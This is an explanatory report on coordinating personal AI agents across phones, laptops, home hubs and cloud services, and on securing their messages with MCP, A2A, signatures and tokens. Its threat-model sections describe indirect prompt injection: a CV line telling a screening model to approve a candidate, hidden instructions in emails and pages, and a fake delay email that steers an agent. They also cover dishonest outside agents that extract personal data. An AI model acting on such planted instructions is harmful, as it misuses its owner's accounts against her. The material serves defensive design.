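# Coordinating personal AI agents across devices and securing the messages between them

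## The agents, their messages and the possible attackers

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person through that person's accounts, apps and devices. For example, it can move an appointment, where a chatbot might only suggest a new time. One person may well have several agents, because the things they act on are in different places. The person's phone has their location, their laptop has their work accounts, a hub at home controls the heating, and a company's server keeps running when the phone's battery is flat. Coordinating the agents means dividing a request among them and getting each one the information it needs. Securing them means ensuring that each one acts only on genuine messages, stays within the permission its owner gave, and works towards what the owner asked for.

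The two jobs conflict. An agent becomes more useful with every calendar, messaging app or payment account it can reach, as CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* points out, but an attacker can also use each of those connections.

### How text becomes an action

At the centre of an agent sits a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. It adds that token to the text and predicts again. Nothing in this can touch a calendar. An ordinary program around the model does the acting, and the two run in a loop:

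1. The program assembles a text that contains the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions that the program is ready to run. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a list of the values it needs.
2. The model continues the text. Where a tool would help, the continuation is a tool call: the name of one tool with the values filled in, in a fixed format.
3. The program recognises the format, runs the function and pastes the result onto the end of the text.
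4. The model continues from there, with another call or with a final answer to the user.

Adding a store of notes that lasts from one session to the next produces roughly what *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent, a system that plans, keeps a memory and acts on digital or physical surroundings through tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for the part of this loop that connects the agent to outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes its three parts: a host, which is the AI application; clients, which the host runs; and servers, which offer the tools. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines the two main kinds of message. A client sends `tools/list`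 to get the names, descriptions and input formats of the available tools. It sends `tools/call` to name one tool and supply the input values, and the server returns either a result or an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again. The specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model chooses which tool to use and when. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

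Since July 2026, MCP has had no sessions. Each request is self-contained and includes the name of the program that sent it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The sender fills in that name itself, so the name does not prove who sent the request.

### Data and instructions in one stream

The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the email that the agent fetched and the result of the last call as one run of text. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an earlier case of this arrangement in the telephone network, where control signals shared a line with callers' voices and a whistle at the right pitch could control the switch. Signaling System 7 fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something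 like a surname. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database can never interpret the surname as a command.

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that separate instructions from data in databases. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him. The model bases its prediction on both that line and the recruiter's instruction. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose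 a distinction that the model itself does not make. They make attacks less likely to succeed, but he suspects that nothing will ever prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the agent, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker wrote or supplied the outside material. In the indirect form, the user may see nothing wrong with the material, since the text can be white on a white page. Images and sound can also carry instructions. In both forms, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

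The owner's own rule, "never send anyone my travel plans", is also just part of the text the agent reads, with no guaranteed precedence over the rest. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* covers an advisory in which three Singapore government agencies warn people not to rely solely on chat instructions to restrain an agent, presumably for this reason. The agencies advise setting the limits in the apps' permissions, which ordinary software enforces.

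### The household and its messages

Suppose a user has an agent on her phone, one on her laptop, one on the hub that runs her home, and one on a company's cloud servers. Her partner has his own agent. Before a morning flight home, she tells the agent on her phone, "If my flight is late, tell my partner, move my first meeting and keep the heating off until I am an hour away."

MCP covers the last step of each errand, where the laptop agent reaches the calendar and the hub agent reaches the thermostat. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers messages between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), A2A is meant to let agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. Huawei already uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare,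 2026) summarizes the standard as four objects. An Agent Card lists an agent's identity, capabilities, address and login method. A task is the unit of work, a message carries text or data about it, and an artifact is the task's output.

A2A is designed for opaque agents, so the sender sees the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not its model, memory or tools. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents for a similar reason. A tool does one well-defined thing, usually predictably, while an agent may reason, negotiate and come back with questions. The difference matters a lot for security, because the hub can check whether the thermostat moved, but the user's agents largely have to trust what an airline's agent tells them.

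Suppose also that the phone agent is the orchestrator, the agent that splits the request into subtasks, and that the cloud agent watches the flight because the phone will be offline in the air. The request then needs about nine kinds of message.

| Message | From and to | Data in it | Authority in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch order | Phone agent to cloud agent | Flight number, date, what counts as late | Checking the flight and setting off the other steps |
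| Meeting order | Phone agent to laptop agent | Which meeting, and acceptable new times | Moving one meeting if a delay notice comes |
| Heating order | Phone agent to hub agent | That she is away, and roughly until when | Control of the heating until she is near |
| Status query | Cloud agent to airline's agent | Flight number, perhaps a booking reference | Reading one flight's status; a booking reference may open much more |
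| Status reply | Airline's agent to cloud agent | New arrival time | None |
| Delay notice | Cloud agent to laptop and hub agents | New arrival time | Triggering the orders they already hold |
| Note to partner | Cloud agent to partner's agent | When she will land | None; his agent should show it to him and stop there |
| Tool calls | Laptop agent to calendar, hub agent to thermostat | Meeting, guests and times; heating setting | Changing one event; changing one setting |
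| Distance notice | Phone agent to hub agent | Her travel time from home | Turning the heating on |

The status reply doesn't authorize anything, but a false one would move a meeting, misinform her partner and leave the house cold. The heating order controls something trivial, but anyone who reads it learns that she is away. The laptop's tool call uses a calendar login that probably gives access to her entire calendar, though the errand needs only one event.

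Few of these messages travel directly between devices. Home routers usually block connections from outside, so a phone in an airport and a hub at home tend to connect to a gateway, a server that relays messages between them.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

Cryptography offers several ways to protect these messages. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. It is fast, but both ends must already share the key, and the phone cannot safely send it to the hub unencrypted. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The hub publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. In practice, most systems use public-key methods to agree on a new symmetric key, then encrypt the messages with that key.

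A digital signature also uses a key pair. The phone computes a short value from the message and the phone's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A signature does not hide the message or show that it is new. In a replay, an attacker records yesterday's signed distance notice and sends it again today, and the signature still passes the check.

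All of this assumes that the hub has the phone's real public key and not an impostor's. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that the recipient already trusts, that a key belongs to a particular name. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind every web address that begins with "https", uses certificates to set up encrypted connections. The server presents its certificate, the two ends agree on fresh keys, and from then on they encrypt everything on that connection and detect tampering. TLS protects each connection separately, so if the phone has a TLS connection to the gateway and the gateway has another to the hub, the gateway can read the messages it passes on. This is called hop-by-hop protection. With end-to-end encryption, the gateway would pass on the messages without being able to read them.

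Usually only the server shows a certificate. The client identifies itself another way, often with an access token, a string that a login service issues and the client presents instead of a password. A token normally has an expiry time and a scope, the set of actions and data it covers. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, A2A uses two existing web standards, OAuth 2.0, which grants access without sharing passwords, and JSON Web Tokens, a compact format for signed tokens.

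None of these devices examines what a message means. A correctly signed and encrypted message can contain a hostile sentence.

### Six attackers

Someone on the network, such as the operator of a fake airport Wi-Fi or a neighbour who has the home password, can read, alter and forge any unprotected message that crosses it. TLS prevents most of this if certificates are properly checked. The attacker can still see which servers the phone contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with them, and can still block messages. Blocking matters here because a delay notice that never arrives leaves colleagues waiting in a meeting room.

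Someone who writes an email or web page has no keys and no position on the network, so they can't read or forge the messages in the table and can only influence what the agents send. If the cloud agent also reads the user's inbox for news from the airline, an email that claims a six-hour delay may be enough to produce a false delay notice, and an instruction hidden in the email may do more harm. The resulting messages are still authentic, because the right agent sends them with the right keys over an encrypted connection.

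Malware on a device can read whatever the device can read, including decrypted messages, and send whatever the device can send. On the laptop, it would see the meeting order and the calendar, and it could use the laptop's tokens and sign with its keys. It could not read the heating order if the phone had encrypted it for the hub alone. Because other agents expect messages from the laptop, the malware could also send them malicious text to act on. An attacker's spread from one compromised agent or device to others is called lateral movement.

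A dishonest outside agent, whether the airline's own or an impostor with a plausible Agent Card, reads the status query and writes the reply, which can be false, hostile or both. It can also respond to the personal agent's messages, which gives it an advantage over the author of an email. It can ask for a booking reference, then a date of birth, and each question may look like a normal part of the task.

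The relay operator runs the gateway, so with hop-by-hop protection it can read and alter everything that passes, forge unsigned orders, and replay old orders. With end-to-end encryption, it can only see addresses, times and sizes, and drop or delay messages. The protocols themselves also expose some information. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires web requests to state the tool's name in a header, so that gateways can route them without opening the body. Under the MCP specification, developers should not copy passwords or personal data into such headers, because intermediaries can see them. The company that hosts the cloud agent has more access than the relay operator, because its server is one of the ends and end-to-end encryption does not keep it out.

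Other people in the home need no technical skill to read some messages or give orders that look like hers. Her partner, a teenager or a guest may know the Wi-Fi password, find the laptop unlocked or talk to the hub in the kitchen. Much of this access is legitimate. If her partner is at home that morning, he is entitled to turn the heating on, regardless of the heating order. Her agents can also expose other people's information, since they hold her partner's messages too. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports from the same advisory that a connected agent may retrieve and share personal information about other people.

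### Three questions about any message

An agent that receives a message has to establish who sent it, whether the sender is allowed to make the request, and whether the request is what the user wanted. These are separate questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the others.

Suppose a stranger's machine claims to be the phone and sends the hub a distance notice. The first check, which uses keys and signatures to verify the sender's identity, should stop it. Now suppose her partner's real agent asks the laptop agent for her full calendar. It passes the identity check but lacks permission, so the laptop needs a record of what each sender may do. Finally, suppose the cloud agent acts on the fake email and sends a delay notice. The notice is wrong, but it passes both checks because it comes from the real cloud agent, which is allowed to send delay notices as part of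 its job.

Signatures and permission lists can't answer the third question, because the answer depends on what the user meant. Software can ask her at important moments, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and showing her the values in a tool call before sending it. But she may be unreachable on a plane. Even without an attacker, an agent can misread what she wanted. Chhabra and colleagues list badly worded requests as one cause of harmful behaviour, and she never specified whether a flight that lands eleven minutes behind schedule counts as late.

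## Choosing where the agents run and which one coordinates

In the household example, the phone gave the orders and a cloud agent watched the flight, but the user could place the work differently. One agent on a company's servers could do all of it, or a gateway on a machine she owns could do it while connected to her devices. The phone could keep control and direct the other devices. Or the agents could coordinate among themselves, with none in charge.

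The four arrangements fail in different places. The table shows what happens to each when one connection at a time is lost, assuming that a thermostat keeps its last setting when no new command arrives.

| Arrangement | Her phone is offline in the air | The home's internet is down | The agent company's servers are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud agent | Everything continues | Partner and meeting continue; heating commands don't arrive | Nothing works |
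| Gateway at home | Everything continues, except jobs that need the phone | It can't follow the flight, but can still switch the heating | Works only if the model runs at home |
| Phone directs | Nothing new happens until she lands | Partner and meeting continue over the mobile network; heating commands don't arrive | Works only if the model runs on the phone |
| Peers | The others carry out orders they already hold | The hub keeps its last order; the rest continue | Nobody watches the flight unless another agent takes over |

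The home gateway can still switch the heating because some smart-home commands don't need to leave the home network. Google's *Home APIs enabling all developers to build for the home* describes a Google Home hub as giving local control over devices that use Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products of different brands work together. An agent on a distant server needs a connection into the home network to control the same devices.

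### One agent in a company's cloud

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent of this kind, on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent gets its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, called Muse Secure VM. The user would send her request in the Muse app or WhatsApp, and Muse would keep checking the flight after she closed the app. Muse connects to email, calendars and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE, so one agent could in principle run the whole errand. Google's Gemini Spark is similar. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, reports Google's statement that Spark keeps working in Google's cloud when the user's device is off, and that it reaches Gmail and Google Calendar.

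Alexa+ is the main agent through which Amazon coordinates its services and connected devices, Shivam writes in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*. Amazon says that Alexa+ can recognise household members and take account of the time of day and where someone is in the house. That would help with the heating, since her partner may be at home.

Meta says that a second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. It also says Muse can use stored passwords but can't see them. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, the model handles placeholders, and a separate program replaces them with the real password or token as the request leaves the machine. If this works as described, a hostile email might trick Muse into misusing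 the user's calendar login but could not get Muse to reveal it.

These are the maker's statements about its own product. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse*, written at the launch, left open how well the defences against prompt injection would hold up. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* has since relayed a report by The Information that a security researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, with the emails and files in it. One compromise in this arrangement exposes roughly that much, because the virtual machine is supposed to keep other people's agents out but holds all the user's accounts together.

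Meta can also read much of the user's data. According to AI Central, company policy, rather than cryptography, kept Meta's staff out of the virtual machine at launch. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that the browser and the model may run outside the virtual machine, and Punto Informatico notes that data leaves it for the model to process and for usage reports. Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that Meta tested a feature on half its employees in which human contractors quietly placed some of Muse's phone calls. Meta rolled the test back after staff objected.

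Meta promises a Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, encrypted with a key only the user holds. It presumably depends on confidential computing, which uses hardware to stop a server's operator from accessing a running program's memory. Whether it also hides the text the model reads depends on where the model runs.

Meta says that Muse asks the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and that she can disconnect any app. If she emails her partner through Muse on the morning of the flight, Muse may hold the note for her approval until she lands, when it is much less useful. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that authorizes what is leaving the machine, so an approval given before take-off might cover the note. The approval would have to be narrow, for example arrival times sent to one address, because permission to email anyone would remove most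 of the protection.

Outside services can also block a cloud agent. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September, citing its terms of service. If an airline did the same, the flight watch would fail even without an attack, and the user would need to know before boarding.

### A gateway that the user hosts

OpenClaw, an agent first published in November 2025, lets a user run the gateway herself. Her phone, laptop and other devices connect to it as nodes, which carry out commands on the device where they run. For example, she could ask the agent before take-off to move a meeting if her flight is delayed. The agent on the gateway watches the flight, and the laptop node moves the meeting if the laptop is awake. If the laptop is asleep, the gateway needs its own login to the calendar.

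Home Assistant, open-source software for running a smart home, divides the work differently. In its *Model Context Protocol*, the home system is the MCP server, and an outside AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude connects to it and uses its tools, so the home gateway does no reasoning.

If the user hosts the gateway herself, no relay company has to see her messages, but the company that runs the model still does. If the gateway sends her inbox to a hosted model to check whether the airline has written, that company receives the inbox. She could avoid this by running a model on her own hardware. Meta describes Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, as built for local agents. However, a model small enough for a home computer will probably be weaker than the best hosted models, and the computer has to stay on.

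An attacker who takes over the gateway gets every login stored there and a connection to every node. The Muse flaw posed a similar risk, but here no company security team is watching and the owner has to install the updates. Flaws in how OpenClaw pairs devices have also given attackers ways in.

Someone in the house can stop an action more easily with an agent running at home than with a cloud agent, because they can unplug it. The owner can also rule out actions beforehand. Shivam's smart-home article notes that Home Assistant users choose individually which devices an AI app may reach. If the owner exposes the thermostat but not the front-door lock, an AI app that has been tricked can't unlock the door.

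### The phone in charge

A phone already has most of what a coordinator needs. *From handset to hub* (Shivam, 2026) lists its mobile connection, its apps, and the owner's accounts, contacts and payment credentials. Apple and Samsung both build on this. Apple's Continuity moves tasks, files and calls between iPhone, Mac, iPad and Watch. Samsung describes its smart glasses as a companion to the phone, with "split computing" dividing processing between them.

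Both cases look more like one assistant reached through several devices than one agent directing others. The research system UFO3 is closer to the arrangement this section covers, because its orchestrator gives subtasks to agents on different devices. Chipmaker Qualcomm expects consumer products to develop the same way, and Shivam quotes its description of the future as "agent-centric, not device-centric". But this is a plan, and Qualcomm sells chips for such devices.

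The phone works well as coordinator at first because it has her flight details and location, and it can ask her right away whether eleven minutes counts as late. But when she turns on flight mode, the coordinator goes offline. Unless the phone has already handed over monitoring of the flight, as it did to the cloud agent in the household example, nobody hears about the delay until she lands.

If the phone's model runs on the phone, the phone can send each device only what that device needs, keeping details of the heating off the laptop and details of the meeting off the hub. However, the phone is easy to lose, and anyone who unlocks it can use the user's accounts and command every other device. The user can stop any action from the phone, but only while it has a signal. Without a signal, an order already on the laptop will run unless it expires first.

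### Agents as peers, and the number of links

Peers have no permanent coordinator. The cloud agent announces the delay, the laptop agent proposes a new meeting time, and the hub agent works out when the house should be warm. A2A suits this style because either side can give the other a task or reply with a question. Data can stay with the agent that uses it, and the rest can keep working if one agent is lost. Stopping an action is harder because the user may have to cancel it at several agents, one of which may be offline.

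Even a household with a firm coordinator needs some of this, because her partner's agent belongs to him and her agent can send it requests but not orders.

Samsung's smart-home system has a centre, because the appliances connect through SmartThings, Samsung's home platform. Shivam's smart-home article nevertheless describes the system's intelligence as spread across the appliances, the Bixby assistant and SmartThings.

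Connecting agents through a centre takes fewer links than connecting every pair. The household has five agents, counting her partner's. If one is the centre, the other four need one link each. If every pair connects, each agent has four links, but each link is shared by two agents, so the total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. For *n* agents, a centre needs *n* − 1 links and full connection needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With ten agents, that is 9 links with a centre and 45 with full connection.

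For every link, the two agents have to pair, keep keys for each other and record what each may ask of the other. Since permission can differ in each direction, ten links can require up to twenty permission records, and somebody has to keep them correct when a laptop is replaced.

The drawback of having only four links is a single point of failure. If the centre goes down, all four links fail, whereas a fully connected household that loses one agent still has six links among the remaining four. An attacker who takes over the centre also gains the relay operator's powers over every message. End-to-end encryption removes most of those powers, and the centre can still relay messages over four network connections. But each pair of agents that talks then needs its own keys, so the security work again grows with the number of pairs.

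Connecting every agent directly to every other isn't clearly safer if a device is compromised. Malware on the laptop could message all four other agents directly. With a centre, its messages must pass through one place that can block them. A centre that forwards everything offers no such protection, so what the centre checks probably matters more than how many links there are.

The errand needs six links. In the message table, the phone agent contacts the cloud, laptop and hub agents, and the cloud agent contacts the laptop, hub and partner's agents. The laptop agent has no reason to talk to the hub or to her partner's agent, so those links can be left out. For a home of this size, these six links, with orders placed on each device before take-off, seem a better compromise than four links or ten.

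### Separating the host that reasons from the device that acts

All four arrangements leave open whether the agent that decides on an action should run on the device that carries it out. Nexilume Research (2026), in *Nexus*, describes a platform that separates the two. The agent's reasoning can run in a cloud container or on a machine near the user, while its commands take effect on a computer or phone that the user selects. A command travels like this:

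1. The agent sends the action to the Nexus cloud service with a credential that covers only the current run, meaning this one request and its follow-ups.
2. The cloud service checks that the run includes this device and this kind of action.
3. A program on the device receives the command, over a connection that the device itself opened, and carries it out.
4. The result goes back through the cloud service to the agent.

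Because the device opens the connection, a home router that blocks incoming traffic is not an obstacle.

Nexus checks device identity, permission and readiness separately. To check a computer's identity, the cloud service sends it a fresh value to sign, then checks the signature against the key registered at pairing. Passing this check gives an agent no rights over the computer. The owner can let an agent read files on a paired computer but not write them, and can limit this permission to one run. The readiness check covers whether the device can act now. If the chosen computer is offline, Nexus returns an error and does not try another one.

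Checking identity, permission and availability separately is useful because each failure calls for a different response. Suppose the cloud agent wants the home hub to keep the heating off. If the machine that answers can't prove it is the hub, the agent should send it nothing. If it is the hub but the permissions for this run don't cover heating, someone has to ask the user. If the hub is genuine and permitted but offline, the agent can wait, or tell the user's partner that the heating may come on.

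Nexilume's own tests support parts of the design. In six trials, the testers withdrew permission after an agent had read something but before it wrote, and Nexus blocked the write every time. Nexus can't take back a command it has already sent. In another test, a worker process failed partway through a task and a replacement took over. The replacement repeated six completed actions per task when there was no record of them, and none when there was. Keeping the record added about 0.9 seconds in normal running. If a worker fails after acting but before recording the action, the record can't show whether the action happened. The tests ran on one machine, with an emulator in place of a real Android phone, so they provide little evidence of how the design would work on a laptop using hotel Wi-Fi.

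The paper also reports that moving heavy file processing out of the cloud cut the cloud capacity needed from two virtual processors to a quarter of one. This hardly matters for the household because its messages are tiny.

Nexus leaves two exposures. The cloud service can read every command and result, so it is a centre in the sense above and carries the same risk. File operations stay inside a chosen folder, but a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) runs with all the powers of the user's account, so an agent allowed to run shell commands on her laptop can reach well beyond that folder.

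### Two agents and one thermostat

So far each device has had one agent controlling it, but Google has made that less likely. Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, reports that on 16 September Google announced Home MCP, through which Claude, OpenClaw and any other agent that can call MCP tools may operate devices connected to Google Home. Google's own Gemini already controls those devices, so, as Shivam points out, there are two paths into the same home: Gemini goes through Google Home directly, and an outside agent goes through Home MCP first.

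Besides controlling devices, the outside agent can see which rooms and devices exist, read their current state and search past events. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* gives the example question "What happened while I was out?" Anyone who can search that log can also learn when the house is usually empty. Google requires the user to authorize each connection through OAuth. It also blocks agents from unlocking doors, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, and warns that connecting one may produce "unexpected or even undesired behavior". For now the feature is in early access in the United States, for subscribers who pay $20 a month.

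Suppose the user's agent reaches the thermostat through Home MCP with orders to keep the heating off. Her partner is at home and cold, so he tells Gemini to turn it on. Shivam describes both paths but gives no rule for conflicts between them. If Google Home carries out commands as they arrive, the later one takes effect. When her agent next reads the thermostat and finds the heating on, it switches it off again. He can then ask Gemini again, and the cycle can repeat. Checks on identity and permission won't stop this, because both agents are genuine, have permission and are following someone's instructions.

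The simplest remedy is to let only one agent set the thermostat and have every other agent send its requests to that one. This hub agent would then see both requests and could apply a rule, for instance that a request from a person in the house takes priority over a standing order from someone who is away. This works only if the other agents can't control the thermostat another way. In Home Assistant, she could block the outside agent from the thermostat and still let it control the lights. Shivam writes that Google sets the restrictions for its whole platform and doesn't let users configure them for each device. There, she may have to choose between connecting the agent and keeping it away from the heating.

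A version check would help where two routes have to remain. *Nexus* has one for browser actions. It numbers each stored observation of a page and rejects any action based on an outdated one. On a thermostat, her agent might read "off" as version 14. Gemini then turns the heating on, which creates version 15. A command from her agent based on version 14 would fail, and the agent would have to read the thermostat again before acting. This prevents an agent from overruling a change it hasn't seen, but it doesn't decide whose wish should prevail. It would also miss a change nobody recorded, such as her partner turning a dial by hand.

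Two agents can also cause an error by carrying out the same instruction. If the laptop agent and a cloud agent both learn of the delay and both have instructions to move the meeting back an hour, the meeting may end up two hours later. An instruction to set the meeting to 11:00 gives the same result however many agents carry it out.

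## Splitting one request across several devices

A shared plan is the usual way to stop two agents from both moving the same meeting. It assigns each subtask to one device and records which subtasks must wait for others. The orchestrator runs the plan, changes it when something goes wrong, and checks at the end that every device is in the state the user asked for.

### From a sentence to subtasks

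An orchestrator first needs to know which devices exist and what they can do, because a language model left to guess may propose steps the home can't carry out. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, give the example of a request to make the bedroom ready for sleep. A model may respond by adjusting the window blinds in a home with no smart blinds. Their agent, IoTGPT, runs on Samsung SmartThings and works like this:

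1. The model classifies the request as a direct command, a question about the home's state, or a trigger-action rule, which is an action that waits for an event.
2. IoTGPT fetches the list of connected devices and their functions from SmartThings and adds it to the text the model reads.
3. The model writes the subtasks and names a device for each. The bedroom request becomes three subtasks: adjust the air conditioner, set the humidifier and dim the sleep light.
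4. The model turns each subtask into commands in the platform's format, with gaps for values such as the temperature.
5. IoTGPT fills the gaps from the user's known preferences, or with cautious defaults where it has none. It shows her the whole proposal once, before anything runs.

The household request is mostly trigger-action rules, since almost nothing should happen unless the flight is late. Once a simple rule is on the home platform, it can run there without another model call. The single review also suits someone about to board, because she can check what the plan counts as late before she leaves.

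IoTGPT stores finished subtasks and their commands for reuse, partly because repeated model calls are slow. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one earlier approach took up to 151 seconds to process a simple instruction.

### The errand as a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which subtasks need the results of others. Each node is a subtask, and an arrow from one to another means that the second waits for the first. The arrows must never form a loop, because every subtask in the loop would then wait forever. The technical name is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The household request could look like this:

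```
A. Watch the flight (cloud)
   ├─ if late ─> B. Tell her partner (cloud)
   ├─ if late ─> C. Move the meeting (laptop)
   └─ if late ─> D. Keep the heating off (hub) ──┐

├─> F. Turn the heating on (hub)
E. Report when she is an hour away (phone) ──────┘
```

B, C and D don't depend on each other, so they can start together as soon as the cloud agent learns of the delay. F needs both D and E. Each node shows what permission its device needs, which matters when one agent passes authority to another.

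Running subtasks in parallel hardly shortens this errand, because the flight takes hours, the calendar change takes seconds, and extra devices can't shorten the longest chain of dependent subtasks. The benefit is that a sleeping laptop doesn't delay the note to her partner.

### How UFO3 runs a graph that can change

*UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system built around such a graph. A planning agent uses a language model to write the graph, and an ordinary program sends the subtasks to agents on the devices.

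The planning agent chooses devices by reading their profiles. A profile combines settings the user enters, tools the device's agent announces, and measurements the device keeps sending, such as memory and current load. In the graph, each subtask has a description in plain English, tips for the device agent, one assigned device, a status and a list of dependencies. An arrow can require that the earlier subtask has finished, that it has succeeded, or that a given condition holds, such as "the flight is late".

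Whenever a subtask finishes or fails, the planning agent may change the graph by adding, removing or rewriting subtasks and arrows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it made an average of 5.9 changes per request, 5.2 of which rewrote an existing subtask. Most of these rewrites passed results along, for example by putting logs from one computer into the instructions for writing a report on another. In the errand, the agent would likewise put the new arrival time into the text of B, C and D.

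Editing a plan while devices are working from it can cause errors. Suppose the airline corrects a mistaken delay notice. The planning agent starts to remove "move the meeting" from the graph, but the program sends that subtask to the laptop a second earlier. UFO3 prevents this with an assignment lock:

1. When a device reports that a subtask has finished or failed, the orchestrator takes the lock and stops sending out new subtasks. Those already running continue.
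2. The planning agent proposes changes to the graph, while further reports wait in a queue.
3. The orchestrator checks the changed graph. It must contain no loops, no subtask may have more than one active device, and the changes may affect only subtasks that haven't started.
4. The orchestrator adds any results that arrived in the meantime, releases the lock and sends out every subtask that is now ready.

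An edit took about 8 to 12 seconds in the tests, and no new subtask could start during that time. The lock also can't recall a subtask already running. If the laptop has begun to move the meeting, the plan needs a new subtask to move it back.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the lock with a formal model, a simplified description of the system that a program can explore state by state. The program explored 7,168 distinct states and found none in which everything waits forever (a deadlock). The model had only three subtasks and three devices, no dependencies between subtasks, and edits that changed nothing. The result is some evidence that the lock itself doesn't cause deadlocks, but the check didn't test whether a language model's edits leave the plan valid.

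### The connection between orchestrator and devices

UFO3 sends messages through its own Agent Interaction Protocol (AIP), which uses the WebSocket standard to keep a two-way connection open between two programs. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach over protocols such as A2A because they think short, separate web requests are poorly suited to long tasks with changing plans.

Under AIP, a device registers, receives commands in a fixed order and returns a result for each. Both ends send heartbeats, small messages that show the connection still works. Most AIP messages are harmless if they arrive twice, but a repeated command might not be, so the protocol's documentation warns against repeating commands without coordination. The documented message fields don't include a signature, so the underlying connection or an added login check has to prove who sent a command.

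AIP carries only text, so devices couldn't always pass files to each other, which caused some failures in the tests. The errand would still work because its messages are short texts, but a request to print her boarding pass at home might fail.

### A phone that goes offline midway

When a device drops out, UFO3 stops sending it work, marks its running subtasks as failed and prompts the planning agent to revise the graph. Meanwhile it tries to reconnect, waiting longer after each attempt.

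Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking UFO3 to run a script on three Linux computers at once and write the running times in Notepad on a Windows computer. They tried this request with three kinds of failure. When one computer disconnected and soon returned, the planning agent created a replacement subtask, which succeeded. When the computer stayed offline, the replacement failed too, but UFO3 finished the rest and noted the missing result. When all three stayed offline, UFO3 reported that the request had failed and didn't make up any running times. Because they tested only one request per kind of failure, the results show that recovery can work but not how often it does.

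Now suppose the cloud agent holds the errand's graph and subtask E is already running when the user puts her phone in flight mode. Under UFO3's rules, the errand could go like this:

1. The orchestrator marks the phone as disconnected and E as failed. The cloud agent keeps watching the flight.
2. The planning agent creates a replacement for E. It fails as well, because the phone is still in the air.
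3. The airline announces a delay. B, C and D run normally, since none of them needs the phone.
4. If the planning agent has given up on E by the time she lands, F can never start and she comes home to a cold house.

Here the plan treats the phone's expected disconnection as a fault. A better plan would start E only when the phone reconnects and give F a second trigger in case it never does. The cloud agent can't take over E, because only the phone has her location, but the agent could estimate her arrival from the landing time and her usual journey. If the phone reconnects after the heating is on, a second command to turn it on changes nothing.

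The outcome is worse if the phone holds the graph. When the coordinator disconnects, UFO3's devices abort all the subtasks they are running for it. This prevents abandoned work from continuing unsupervised, but it also means that putting the phone in flight mode would cancel the flight watch.

A subtask marked as failed may have succeeded. For example, a laptop could move a meeting and then lose its connection before reporting back. An agent should check the calendar for the change before anyone retries the subtask.

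### UFO3's own test

Zhang and colleagues tested UFO3 on 55 tasks based on requests from five volunteers. The volunteers judged that it completed 39 of the tasks, or 70.9%. A language model judged the subtasks separately and counted 83.3% as complete. The task rate is lower because one failed subtask can make a whole task fail. If a task had four subtasks that each independently succeeded 83.3% of the time, all four would succeed 48% of the time. UFO3 did better than that, perhaps because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

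A task took 243.7 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 31% less than running everything in sequence. They calculated the sequential time of 352.5 seconds by adding 63.3 seconds of planning to 289.2 seconds of subtasks, rather than timing a separate run. The saving comes from pieces of work that did overlap, but a system designed to do one thing at a time might have spent less time planning.

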